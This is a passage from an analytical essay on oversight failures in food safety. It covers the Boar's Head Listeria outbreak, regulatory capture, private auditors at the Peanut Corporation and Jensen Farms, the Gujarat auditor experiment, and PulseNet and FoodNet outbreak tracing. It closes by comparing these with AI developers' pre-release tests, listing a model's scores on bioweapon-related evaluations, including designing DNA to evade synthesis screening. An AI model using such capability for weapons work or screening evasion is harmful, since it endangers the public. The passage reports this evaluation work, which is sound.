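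FSIS left the larger question, whether to rewrite its *Listeria* rule, to NACMCF, the advisory committee that wrote the standard HACCP principles. The committee was to report by 2026, but the Department of Agriculture disbanded it in March 2025.

In August 2025 the department said that federal inspectors would replace Virginia's at Jarratt, with 90 days of closer monitoring after the plant reopened (Henderson, *USDA Taking Over Boar's Head Inspections From State Officials*, 2025). Production resumed on 2 February 2026 (Western Livestock Journal, *Boar's Head reopens Virginia plant*, 2026). Natalie Dyenson, the company's chief food safety officer, said the building had been "rebuilt from the inside out" (WUSF, 2026). Boar's Head no longer makes liverwurst, and Quality Assurance Magazine reports that the plant now uses controls consistent with Alternative 2.

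Replacing the inspectors may matter less than the other changes. Fortune (2025) reported that inspectors had also recorded mould, insects and meat residue at Boar's Head plants in Indiana and Arkansas over about six years. Neither state was among the 12 that FSIS listed as supplying inspectors to federal plants, so the inspectors there were presumably federal. The Banner reported that recent inspections found similar problems at another of the company's Virginia plants, in Petersburg.

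The most useful change, regular swabbing of ready-to-eat plants, has yet to begin. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reports that FSIS will phase it in nationwide from January to March 2027. Inspectors will take four swabs with each product sample, two from surfaces that touch food and two from other surfaces. At Jarratt that would have meant 48 swabs a year. One of the 60 surface swabs taken in July 2024 was positive. At that rate, 48 random swabs would have a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one positive. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single positive. Testing for other *Listeria* species should improve the odds. FSIS has not published the results of its pilot.

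The public does not yet know whether anyone will face charges, or what the government concluded about its own staff. Marler (2026), in *I Asked USDA Where the Boar’s Head Criminal Investigation Stands*, reported that FSIS had stopped citing possible interference with law enforcement as a reason to withhold records. That could mean a criminal case has moved elsewhere, ended or never advanced far. The USDA Office of Inspector General was also reviewing how FSIS had handled the plant, but the public safety section of its report to Congress for October 2025 to March 2026 describes three animal-fighting cases and does not mention a review of Boar's Head.

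### Four explanations that people call capture

When an inspector lets a bad plant keep running, critics often say the company has captured the inspector. They may mean that the company bribed the inspector, that the inspector had come to depend on the company, that superiors discouraged action, or that there were too few inspectors. Each problem needs a different remedy and should leave different evidence.

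Brazil provides the clearest recent example of bribery. In March 2017 federal police raided meat companies in an operation called Carne Fraca ("weak meat"). They accused agriculture ministry inspectors of taking bribes to issue health certificates without proper checks and to let spoiled meat through. The ministry suspended 33 officials and closed three plants, though it disputed some of the police's claims about the meat. The United States began re-inspecting all Brazilian meat on arrival, and by June it had turned away 11 per cent of the fresh beef, compared with about 1 per cent from other countries.

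The record does not suggest that the inspectors at Jarratt were bribed. Bribed inspectors would probably have produced clean paperwork for a dirty plant, but these inspectors recorded the plant's violations in detail in the government's database, and nobody has published evidence of a payment.

Inspectors at Jarratt worked inside the plant every day, met its managers weekly and relied on the company to maintain their office. In 2019 the same meetings covered violations, new flooring for the inspectors' office and a leaking toilet in their restroom. Working this closely with a company could make inspectors reluctant to shut its plant, or they could get used to the plant's condition.

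Research on other food inspections shows that inspectors' familiarity with a site and their schedules can affect what they report. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition* (2018), studied Florida restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7 to 17.5 per cent more violations than inspectors making their second visit. Part of the gap came from differences in how strict individual inspectors were, and part from seeing the restaurant for the first time. Ibanez and Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), found that inspectors cited fewer violations after more hours of inspecting that day, and when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They cited more after visiting a place that had done badly.

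Familiarity may therefore have led the Jarratt inspectors to under-report problems or treat serious ones as routine. But it cannot explain why, in 2022, visiting federal specialists found pages of defects and still decided not to return. The record shows conditions in which dependence could develop, but not that dependence changed any decision.

**Pressure from superiors.** Some hog inspectors have sworn that they were yelled at for stopping the line. No Jarratt inspector has published a comparable statement, but FSIS has withheld internal discussions about its inquiries, so the lack of one is weak evidence that there was no pressure. The district office had the power to suspend the plant, and the inspectors' superiors could read the same database.

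Federal inspectors have since lost one protection against such pressure. In March 2025 President Trump, citing national security, removed FSIS and many other agencies from the law on collective bargaining, and that August the Department of Agriculture cancelled the inspectors' union contracts. These changes came too late to affect the outbreak, when state employees were doing the inspections, but they do affect the federal inspectors who replaced them.

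**A lack of staff or time** could explain why the plant kept running. FSIS aims to pay half of what states spend on these inspections, but Congress had not increased the funding since fiscal year 2020, and the states had to absorb the rising costs. Even so, the inspectors at Jarratt completed about eight checks per working day in the first half of 2024 and found many violations. Any shortage probably mattered more higher up, where someone needed time to review the records as a whole. The evidence for this explanation is modest, but stronger than the evidence for bribery or pressure.

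None of the four is needed to explain what happened. An honest, independent and well-staffed team could have written the same 69 records and watched employees clean up each time, without the rules ever requiring anyone to stop production. The 1996 *Salmonella* standard required a stop at the third failed round of tests, until the courts struck it down. In its review, FSIS asks inspectors and supervisors to look harder for patterns, but it does not say how many repeat violations should close a plant.

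## Private auditors paid by the companies they audit

FSIS keeps inspectors in meat plants, but the FDA oversees most other food and inspects plants far less often. Many companies that buy ingredients therefore require their suppliers to pass a private audit, in which a third-party auditor examines the plant and gives it a score. The supplier usually pays the auditor and often chooses it. Two American suppliers received "superior" ratings from such auditors shortly before their food killed people.

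### Peanut Corporation of America, 2008–2009

The Peanut Corporation of America made peanut paste and peanut butter in Blakely, Georgia. Kellogg, one of its customers, required an annual audit. In 2008, the Peanut Corporation paid the American Institute of Baking (AIB), which audits thousands of food plants, to do it.

AIB's auditor, Eugene Hatfield, was an expert in fresh produce. According to *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors* in The New York Times, he had less than a day to check a plant that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month, and the managers knew he was coming. He did not know that *Salmonella* readily contaminates peanuts, and the audit did not require him to test for it. He reportedly asked for more time, but the company would pay for extra time only in future audits. Hatfield confirmed that the plant had a system for testing its products, but the audit indicates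 that he never asked to see the *Salmonella* results. On 27 March 2008 he rated the plant "superior".

The FDA counted 12 positive *Salmonella* results from the plant's own tests between June 2007 and September 2008 in products that the company later shipped, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA Releases PCA Inspection Report* (2009). Managers said they had shipped only after a second test came back negative. CIDRAP News' *FDA says firm sold peanut products before test results* reported that the FDA later found some of their statements did not match the company's documents.

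At least 691 people in 46 states and Canada fell ill and nine died, according to *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013). The New York Times put the number sickened at about 22,500, including unreported cases. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that AIB had also given the company's Texas plant a "superior" certificate in 2008, and that *Salmonella* turned up there the next year.

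Bart Stupak, the congressman who led the House inquiry, blamed a "cozy relationship" between auditor and supplier. That can't be the whole explanation, because auditors and inspectors whom the Peanut Corporation did not pay also missed the problem. The insurer AIG, which had its own money at stake, paid for another audit before selling the company recall insurance. Its auditor found nearly two dozen "minor" problems and scored the plant 91 out of 100, which the auditing firm considered low. State inspectors also found only minor problems. FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* (2009) lists a five-hour government inspection in 2007, and FDA records show that another in June 2008 took nine and a half hours.

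Nestlé did better by sending its own staff. They visited Blakely in 2002 and found rodent droppings, insects and no plan for hazards such as *Salmonella*, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). They found similar problems at the Texas plant in 2006, and Nestlé refused to buy from the company. Hatfield visited Blakely six years after Nestlé did, so the two auditors may have seen different conditions. But Nestlé's staff were deciding what went into Nestlé's own food, and they looked for the right hazard.

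The "superior" rating may itself have done harm. Workers at the plant cited the audits when The New York Times asked why they had not pursued their concerns.

### Jensen Farms, 2011

Jensen Farms, a family business in Colorado, grew and packed cantaloupes. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012), one large retailer supplied a list of about ten acceptable auditing firms, the farm hired Primus Labs from that list, and Primus subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety.

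On 25 July 2011 Bio Food Safety's auditor, James Dilorio, spent about four hours at the packing shed and scored it 96 per cent, or "superior". He recorded three major deficiencies: wooden surfaces on the packing tables, no hot water for washing hands, and doors left open to pests. He also noted on the front page that the farm washed its melons in water without an antimicrobial solution such as chlorine. He took off no points for this because Primus's policy was to deduct points only for breaking FDA regulations, and the FDA had issued only guidance for melons. Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, told the committee's staff that "guidelines are opinions" and "regulations are law".

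FDA investigators arrived on 10 September and took 39 samples, of which 13 contained *Listeria*. They also found hard-to-clean felt brushes and water pooling on the floor. The FDA named two probable causes, the untreated wash water and second-hand equipment built for another crop. Both were new since the previous audit, in August 2010, when Walzel scored the farm at 95 per cent. The farm said Walzel had suggested after that audit that it replace its old cooling machine. It then bought a machine that had processed potatoes. Walzel, who had earlier consulted for the farm, said he did not remember whether he had given advice.

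The outbreak made 147 people ill in 28 states and killed 33 of them, according to the CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2011, updated 2012).

Dilorio accurately described the wash water on the first page of his audit, where any buyer could have read it. The audit failed at validation, because a farm could meet Primus's standard without any means of killing bacteria in its wash water. Buyers seem to have looked mainly at the grade. Executives at the farm's distributor, Frontera Produce, could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

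Primus carried out about 15,000 audits a year, and 98.7 per cent of its audits in 2010 ended in a pass. Growers know what is on the checklist and can prepare, so a high pass rate does not prove that auditors were lenient. But it does limit what a buyer can learn from a pass. If 5 per cent of the facilities were dangerous, Primus would have passed about three-quarters of the dangerous ones even if every facility it failed was dangerous.

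### Why buyers rely on audits, and what research says about them

Audits are cheap for the buyer because the supplier normally pays. The New York Times found that some cost as little as $1,000, whereas the FDA spent $8,000 to inspect a plant. A certificate also gives the buyer some protection if customers sue. Powell and colleagues add that retailers use audits to shift responsibility for safety back to suppliers, and that a supplier who wants to sell to a big retailer has little choice but to accept.

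Relying on a certificate can still be expensive. *Food Safety Inspections Challenged* reports that Kellogg lost $70 million in the peanut outbreak. Kellogg's chief executive told Congress that the company had also relied on suppliers' test certificates and its own testing of ingredients.

Powell and colleagues reviewed outbreaks at firms that had passed audits or inspections. In 2010 eggs from an Iowa producer with a "superior" AIB rating made about 2,000 people ill. In 2007 the plant that made a children's snack called Veggie Booty was rated "excellent", but the audit did not cover the supplier of its contaminated spices. The review lists several weaknesses:

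- An auditor sees one day's work and only the records that the company provides.
- A checklist can leave out the hazard that matters, and an auditor who follows it closely may not notice.
- Companies often choose the cheapest quote, which tends to buy the least time on site.
- A company that gets a poor score may not hire the same auditor again.
- An auditor cannot close a plant, and neither the auditor nor the company has to tell the government about a failure.

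These cases show how audits fail but not how often. As Powell and colleagues acknowledge, most food companies undergo audits or inspections, so nearly any company behind an outbreak will have passed one. Nobody can count the outbreaks that audits prevented. The review found no study that compared private audit scores with later outbreaks. The nearest evidence came from government restaurant inspections. A study of more than 160,000 inspections in Tennessee found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and the rest.

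Powell and colleagues want to keep audits, but they recommend unannounced visits, tests for microbes, audits by the buyers, and staff at the buying company who can understand the results. They write that companies which blame the auditor for an outbreak "should also blame themselves".

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment changes what auditors report comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant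 cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

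1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot. A plant could not shop around for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
2. **Payment from a common pool.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. The fee covered the cost of real measurements and did not depend on the findings.
3. **Repeat checks.** Engineers from independent colleges went back to a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Half of these checks took place within 10 days of the audit.
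4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of the plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups across all pollutants, using figures calculated from the study's results.

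| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (falsely reported as within the limit) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old rules, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit. For particulates (soot and dust), they placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The repeat checks found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

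Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop was mainly in water pollution and almost entirely among the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

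Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by how the regulator punished violations. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was under one and a half times the limit.

The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

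### How far the result applies to food

No comparable experiment on food auditors seems to exist, and one would be harder to run. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. *Salmonella* is patchy, and a plant may have cleaned up since the audit, so a later test that disagreed with the audit would not show that the auditor had lied. But in both industries, auditors report on customers who can go elsewhere next year. The Gujarat study is the best available test of that arrangement because it changed the arrangement for randomly chosen plants and then measured their pollution independently.

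Gujarat's reforms would not have fixed everything that went wrong in the two American outbreaks. Gujarat's auditors knew what to measure and filed false numbers, but Hatfield did not know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*. Dilorio accurately reported the untreated water to buyers who did nothing about it, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant. Assigning both men by lot and paying them from a pool would not have taught Hatfield about the risk or strengthened the weak standard. Repeat checks would have had a better chance if the second team took its own swabs.

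### What private auditors offer that governments lack

One argument for private auditors is that governments are unlikely to hire enough inspectors to replace them. Ronald Doering, writing on food law, cites an estimate that private food auditing in the United States is ten times the size of the federal government's effort. Nine leading firms carry out more than 200,000 audits and inspections a year in over 100 countries.

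Private standards can also change faster than government rules. By January 2012, four months after investigators reached Jensen Farms, many large retailers had begun testing melons for *Listeria* and other bacteria, and Primus expected buyers to immediately demand swabs during audits. FSIS will start its routine swabbing of ready-to-eat meat plants in 2027, more than two years after the Boar's Head outbreak. A large retailer can demand more than the law requires, although Primus's president said his firm would be "a rogue element" if it held growers to a higher standard on its own.

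Expertise is a good reason to use private auditors only if it fits what they are auditing. Costco's head of food safety said that AIB's people knew bakeries but not peanut butter or beef plants. Some governments are now bringing AI under audit laws, and Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on the government's technical knowledge, staff and speed. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) warns that safety auditors depend on the cooperation of the company they audit and often struggle to get evidence. He expects trade secrets and privacy law to make this worse for AI.

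Brundage and colleagues accept that payment by the audited company is a problem. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could serve a plant and threatened auditors with decertification, but 29 per cent of readings were still false. Its results are therefore a reason to put new payment models and independent repeat checks ahead of further rules on auditors' conduct.

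## How outbreaks are traced when inspection has failed

Plans, inspectors and private auditors all failed to stop the outbreaks at Boar's Head, the Peanut Corporation and Jensen Farms. Health officials found the contaminated food by working backwards from the patients. Much of the American system for doing this grew out of a 1993 outbreak, when undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box infected people with *E. coli* O157. The outbreak made more than 700 people ill and killed four children, according to FoodNavigator's *More than 270,000 illnesses avoided annually, claims PulseNet analysis* (2016). Experts concluded that officials could have stopped it sooner if all public health laboratories had run the same DNA test and shared the results.

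An outbreak can go unnoticed when it causes only a few cases in each of a dozen states, because each state's cases can look like chance. The CDC and several state laboratories therefore set up PulseNet, a network that compares bacteria from patients across the country. *PulseNet* (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, 2001) reports that the network began in 1996 with 10 laboratories and one germ, *E. coli* O157:H7. Within five years it covered four kinds of bacteria and had 46 state laboratories. By its twentieth anniversary it had 83 state and federal laboratories, according to Food Safety News' *Researchers say PulseNet reaches far beyond outbreak control* (2016).

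### From a patient's sample to a recall

An investigation of a bacterial outbreak usually goes like this:

1. A sick person sees a doctor, who sends a sample to a clinical laboratory. If the laboratory finds *Salmonella*, for example, it reports the case and passes the bacteria to a public health laboratory.
2. The public health laboratory reads the strain's genome, which is several million letters of DNA long, and adds it to PulseNet's database.
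3. PulseNet staff compare the genome with those from other patients. Bacteria make occasional errors when they copy their DNA, so strains with a recent common ancestor differ by only a few letters. Several patients with nearly identical bacteria form a cluster, and probably caught them from the same source.
4. Interviewers ask these patients what they ate before they fell ill, and look for a food that comes up more often than it would among healthy people.
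5. Investigators follow invoices and delivery records back from the shops or restaurants to find a supplier they have in common. This is called traceback.
6. Officials test the suspected food and the plant that made it. If they find the germ, they sequence it and compare it with the patients' strain.
7. The company recalls the food and health agencies warn the public. If the other evidence is strong, they may do this before any test of the food comes back positive.

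Tracing an outbreak starts with recorded illnesses, and most illnesses are never recorded. According to CDC's *About FoodNet*, an illness enters the records only if the patient seeks care, the doctor takes a sample, the laboratory tests for the right germ and finds it, and someone reports the result. The CDC estimates that 29 *Salmonella* cases go unreported for every one confirmed, so about 97 per cent are missed. At that rate, an outbreak that made 300 people ill would produce about ten confirmed cases, or one per state if they were spread evenly over ten states.

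The later steps take weeks. For bacteria such as *Salmonella*, CDC outbreak notices usually say it takes three to four weeks to establish whether a sick person is part of an outbreak. For *Cyclospora*, a parasite that can cause weeks of diarrhoea, CDC's *Surveillance of Cyclosporiasis* (2026) estimates that a report reaches the agency six weeks after the first symptoms. People may keep eating the contaminated food in the meantime.

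The known patients infected with the *Listeria* strain in Boar's Head liverwurst were spread across 19 states, an average of about three per state. Sequencing matched their infections to liverwurst that Maryland officials had found in a shop, and the next day Boar's Head extended its recall to the rest of the plant's products.

Investigators can use interviews and delivery records to identify the food behind an outbreak even without the pathogen's genome. In the summer of 2026, *Cyclospora* on iceberg lettuce caused 12,883 confirmed cases in 21 states and two deaths, according to CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026). Whole-genome sequencing is not available for *Cyclospora*, so laboratories compare a few genetic markers, which separate strains less precisely. Michigan officials reviewed the meals of 190 patients who had eaten at Taco Bell and found that 90 per cent had eaten iceberg lettuce.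 This is weak evidence on its own, because many of the chain's dishes contain lettuce. But the FDA then traced the lettuce from the affected restaurants to a single supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which recalled it on 17 July.

Two days later the FDA withdrew a positive test on the company's lettuce as a false alarm. CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026) reported that the agency had no other confirmed positive at that point. The case against the lettuce still held up. The markers later showed that the patients' parasites were related, and infections fell from more than 1,000 on the worst day before the recall to fewer than two a day in August. In FactCheck.org's *Democrats Overstate Role of Monitoring Program Change in Parasitic Outbreak* (2026), Craig Hedberg, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, called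 people the "ultimate bioassay" for contaminated food. He said that nobody can test everything people eat, but anything they eat may reveal contamination.

### What whole-genome sequencing changed

For most of its history PulseNet used an older method called pulsed-field gel electrophoresis. A technician cuts the bacteria's DNA with an enzyme and uses an electric field to pull the pieces through a gel, which sorts them by size into a pattern of bands like a barcode. The pattern depends on where the enzyme cuts and reveals little about the rest of the genome. According to *Whole Genome and Core Genome Multilocus Sequence Typing and Single Nucleotide Polymorphism*, a study of a 2013 outbreak from cheese, closely related *Listeria* could produce different patterns and unrelated *Listeria* could produce the same one. Investigators can therefore miss patients who belong to an outbreak, or include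 patients who ate something else, which makes it harder to identify the shared food through interviews.

Sequencing reads nearly all of a bacterium's DNA, so investigators can count the differences between two strains. This helps most with small clusters. *The European Union One Health 2024 Zoonoses Report* credits sequencing with linking *Listeria* cases that would otherwise have looked unconnected.

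Sequencing also helps investigators connect illnesses that are years apart. Barkley, Gosciminski and Miller (2016), in *Whole-Genome Sequencing Detection of Ongoing Listeria Contamination at a Restaurant*, traced three 2014 cases to a Rhode Island restaurant and linked it to another case from 2013. *Metagenomics*, a review of DNA methods, describes *Listeria* illnesses between 2010 and 2015 that investigators linked to two plants of one ice cream producer. Investigators had generally looked for *Listeria* cases within 120 days of each other, which is far too short a window for an outbreak like that.

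A company with a persistent strain in its drains can therefore be linked to patients who fell ill long ago. That gives the company a reason to get rid of the strain, but it could also make the company reluctant to test closely, because its own samples might provide the link.

Investigators who find a match still need the interviews and delivery records to identify the source, because two plants can carry the same strain if they bought from the same contaminated supplier.

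### How many illnesses PulseNet prevents

*An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet* (Scharff, Besser and colleagues, 2016) provides the main estimate, using data from 1994 to 2009. It estimates both a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect occurs when officials find contaminated food sooner and a recall removes it before more people eat it. The indirect effect occurs when companies and regulators change what they do because they learn what went wrong or fear being exposed. The table shows the direct estimates beside the indirect ones for each germ, which come from Krisberg (2016).

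| Illnesses prevented per year | *Salmonella* | *E. coli* | *Listeria* | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes by companies and regulators | 266,522 | 9,489 | 56 | $507 million |
| Faster recalls | 16,994 | 2,819 | No estimate | $37 million |

The first row accounts for about 93 per cent of the prevented illnesses. If the estimate is roughly right, PulseNet prevents far more illness by changing how companies and regulators behave than by getting contaminated food off the shelves.

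States joined PulseNet at different times, so Scharff and colleagues estimated the indirect effect by comparing changes in reported illness between states that had joined and states that had not. A nationwide change such as the 1996 HACCP rule should affect both groups and largely cancel out. This design is stronger than the before-and-after comparison behind the best-known estimate for HACCP. The two studies cover some of the same years and may include some of the same illnesses, so their totals should not be added together.

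The comparison between states still has weaknesses. States that joined early or took part more fully may also have had better health departments, which would make PulseNet look more effective than it was. The comparison would also miss some of the benefit, because a national company that becomes more careful protects customers in every state, including those outside the network. The estimate also depends heavily on the adjustment for undiagnosed illness. With 29 unreported cases for each confirmed one, 266,522 illnesses would correspond to fewer than 9,000 confirmed cases. The CDC, which runs PulseNet, paid for the study.

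The evidence that PulseNet is worth its cost is stronger than the evidence for its total benefit. The network cost public health agencies $7.3 million a year, so the savings from faster recalls alone would have covered that five times over. An earlier analysis, *Costs and benefits of a subtype-specific surveillance system for identifying Escherichia coli*, found that a smaller system for *E. coli* O157:H7 would break even if it prevented just five infections a year.

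The evidence on sequencing is weaker. Brown, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program*, found that each additional 1,000 genomes in the public database was associated with about six fewer illnesses a year from each of three germs. This is a correlation from a period when much else about food safety changed, and the researchers worked at the FDA, which runs the programme they evaluated.

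### A check that does not need the company's help

Outbreak detection begins with samples from patients, so the company cannot choose what it covers or prepare for it as it can for an audit. It can reveal a hazard that the company left out of its plan, as at Jensen Farms, or wrongly dismissed, as at Boar's Head. It also tests the regulator, whose own algorithm had not flagged the Boar's Head plant.

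Companies have a strong reason to avoid being identified this way. Robert Scharff, who led the PulseNet study, told Ohio State University that businesses had responded to publicity, lawsuits and lost revenue by policing themselves better. This partly supports the Mercatus Center's case for relying on outbreak tracing and publicity. FSIS objected in 1996 that patients can seldom tell which food made them ill, but PulseNet can now often identify the food when a single strain causes a large outbreak.

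FSIS's objection still holds for scattered illnesses. If a chicken company's products make a few people ill in each of many places, with several different strains, the illnesses may never show up as a cluster. That may be one reason *Salmonella* illness from poultry has stayed level while PulseNet has improved. Outbreak detection also works only after people have been hurt, which would be much harder to accept if the missed hazard were an AI model that could help someone build a weapon.

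### FoodNet's reduction from eight germs to two

PulseNet finds outbreaks, while the government designed a second programme, FoodNet, to measure whether foodborne illness is rising or falling. *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* (Wells and Armour, 2026) traces FoodNet's origin to the same hamburger deaths. The CDC, the FDA, FSIS and 10 state health departments have run it together since 1995. Most disease surveillance is passive, meaning that agencies wait for cases to be reported, but FoodNet's is active, with staff regularly contacting more than 700 clinical laboratories and auditing them to make sure that no infection is missing. Staff also survey laboratories, doctors and the public to estimate how many illnesses go undiagnosed. The programme covers 16 per cent of the population, and its annual results are the nearest thing the country has to a "report card"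 on foodborne illness, a phrase from *Foodborne Diseases Active Surveillance Network*, a history of the programme's first two decades.

On 1 July 2025 the CDC made reporting optional for six of the eight germs tracked by FoodNet: *Campylobacter*, *Cyclospora*, *Listeria*, *Shigella*, *Vibrio* and *Yersinia*. States must still report *Salmonella* and the group of *E. coli* that includes O157. The public learned of the change only in August, from NBC News. According to Food Safety Tech's *The CDC quietly scaled back FoodNet from Eight to just Two Pathogens*, the CDC said funding had not kept pace with the cost of tracking all eight. The agency also says on its website that other systems now monitor the same infections, and its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has described the change as removing duplicate work.

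The funding explanation is plausible. Barbara Kowalcyk, who directs a food safety institute at George Washington University, said that FoodNet had never had enough money to track eight germs, though its funding had not been cut. Its budget stayed at $5 million to $6 million a year for a decade while salaries and laboratory costs rose, according to a letter to senators published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026). The Meat Institute, an industry group, signed the letter alongside consumer organisations.

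The claim of duplication is weaker, because the other systems are mostly passive and depend on states to send in cases. This difference could matter for *Listeria*. FoodNet's figures would have been an obvious way to check whether illness falls once FSIS starts routinely swabbing ready-to-eat plants. The CDC can still attempt the comparison using *Listeria* cases it collects through another programme, but with less assurance that the reports are complete.

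During the lettuce outbreak, several Democrats in Congress blamed the FoodNet change. Most of the experts who spoke to FactCheck.org disagreed. FoodNet is meant to measure trends, other systems look for outbreaks, and none of FoodNet's 10 states was in the Midwestern cluster where the outbreak was first recognised. The coalition argues more modestly in its letter that FoodNet helps with outbreaks too. It cites evidence that outbreaks in FoodNet states have fewer victims on average, and notes that Maryland, which found the contaminated liverwurst, is a FoodNet state. But those states may simply have stronger health departments.

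The country lost the means to interpret its case numbers. According to *Experts Set Record Straight on FoodNet, CDC Cuts* (Henderson, 2026), the CDC received reports of 19,595 *Cyclospora* cases acquired in the United States from May to August 2026, compared with 1,180 in the same months of 2025. Subtracting the lettuce outbreak leaves about 6,700, still more than five times the 2025 figure. Some of those people may have eaten the same lettuce without anyone making the connection, and others may have been diagnosed only because doctors now have easier tests. FoodNet tracked changes in testing, and Kowalcyk said it could have helped distinguish a real increase from better detection.

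Other cuts probably did more to slow the response. In March 2025 HHS ended $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants that had paid for staff, laboratories and data systems in state and local health departments, according to a letter from the congressman Greg Stanton (2026). Joel Barratt, who led the CDC laboratory that tests for parasites during outbreaks, said his unit had lost eight people and had three left. After staff cuts, the FDA suspended a quality-control programme for food-testing laboratories, including planned work on detecting *Cyclospora* in spinach. In August 2026, with cases still rising, the Department of Agriculture was closing two *Cyclospora* research projects, as FOX 2 Detroit's *Cyclospora research projects shuttered as US cases climb* (2026) reported.

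Some of the criticism went too far. Stanton wrote that the CDC had disbanded its parasite division, but John Besser, a former CDC official who co-wrote the PulseNet study, told Henderson that it had lost only the operations funded by the US foreign aid agency. Those employees normally worked on malaria abroad, though they could also help in a domestic outbreak.

HHS denies that the cuts have made outbreaks harder to find or stop. Its spokeswoman told Wells and Armour that staff reductions had not affected FDA investigators, and that the president's 2027 budget proposes an extra $33 million for food safety. The coalition is asking Congress for $37 million more for the CDC's food safety programme alone, which received $74 million in 2025.

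The CDC declared the lettuce outbreak over on 11 September 2026, and the FDA had closed its investigation by early October. FoodNet reporting for the six germs still appears to be optional.

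## How AI developers test their own models and what outsiders can check

Outbreak tracing starts after people fall ill, but AI developers try to find dangerous abilities before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report of more than 200 pages, describes in detail how one company tests for them. Fable and Mythos are two versions of the same model. Fable is for the general public and blocks many requests about biology and cyberattacks, while Mythos blocks fewer and is open only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic published the report on 1 September and released an upgrade with the same two versions on 9 November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

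### One hazard, from threat to release

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, so it assumed the model had and applied the safeguards for that level. A patty plant does the same when it cooks every batch as though the beef carried *Salmonella*. It was harder to decide whether the model had reached CB-2. Anthropic ran five kinds of automated test and set a score for each that it would consider notable. The first three in the table relate to CB-1 and the last two to CB-2.

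| Automated test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long planning tasks in virology | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions that include images | 0.221, the average for experts | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | All criteria met for 10 of 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than three-quarters of human participants | Reached |
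| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (a harmless virus) | Better than a specialised protein model | Reached |

The model reached the notable score on four of the five tests. Anthropic treats these scores as early signs rather than limits, and it also gave a lot of weight to the opinions of people who had worked with the model.

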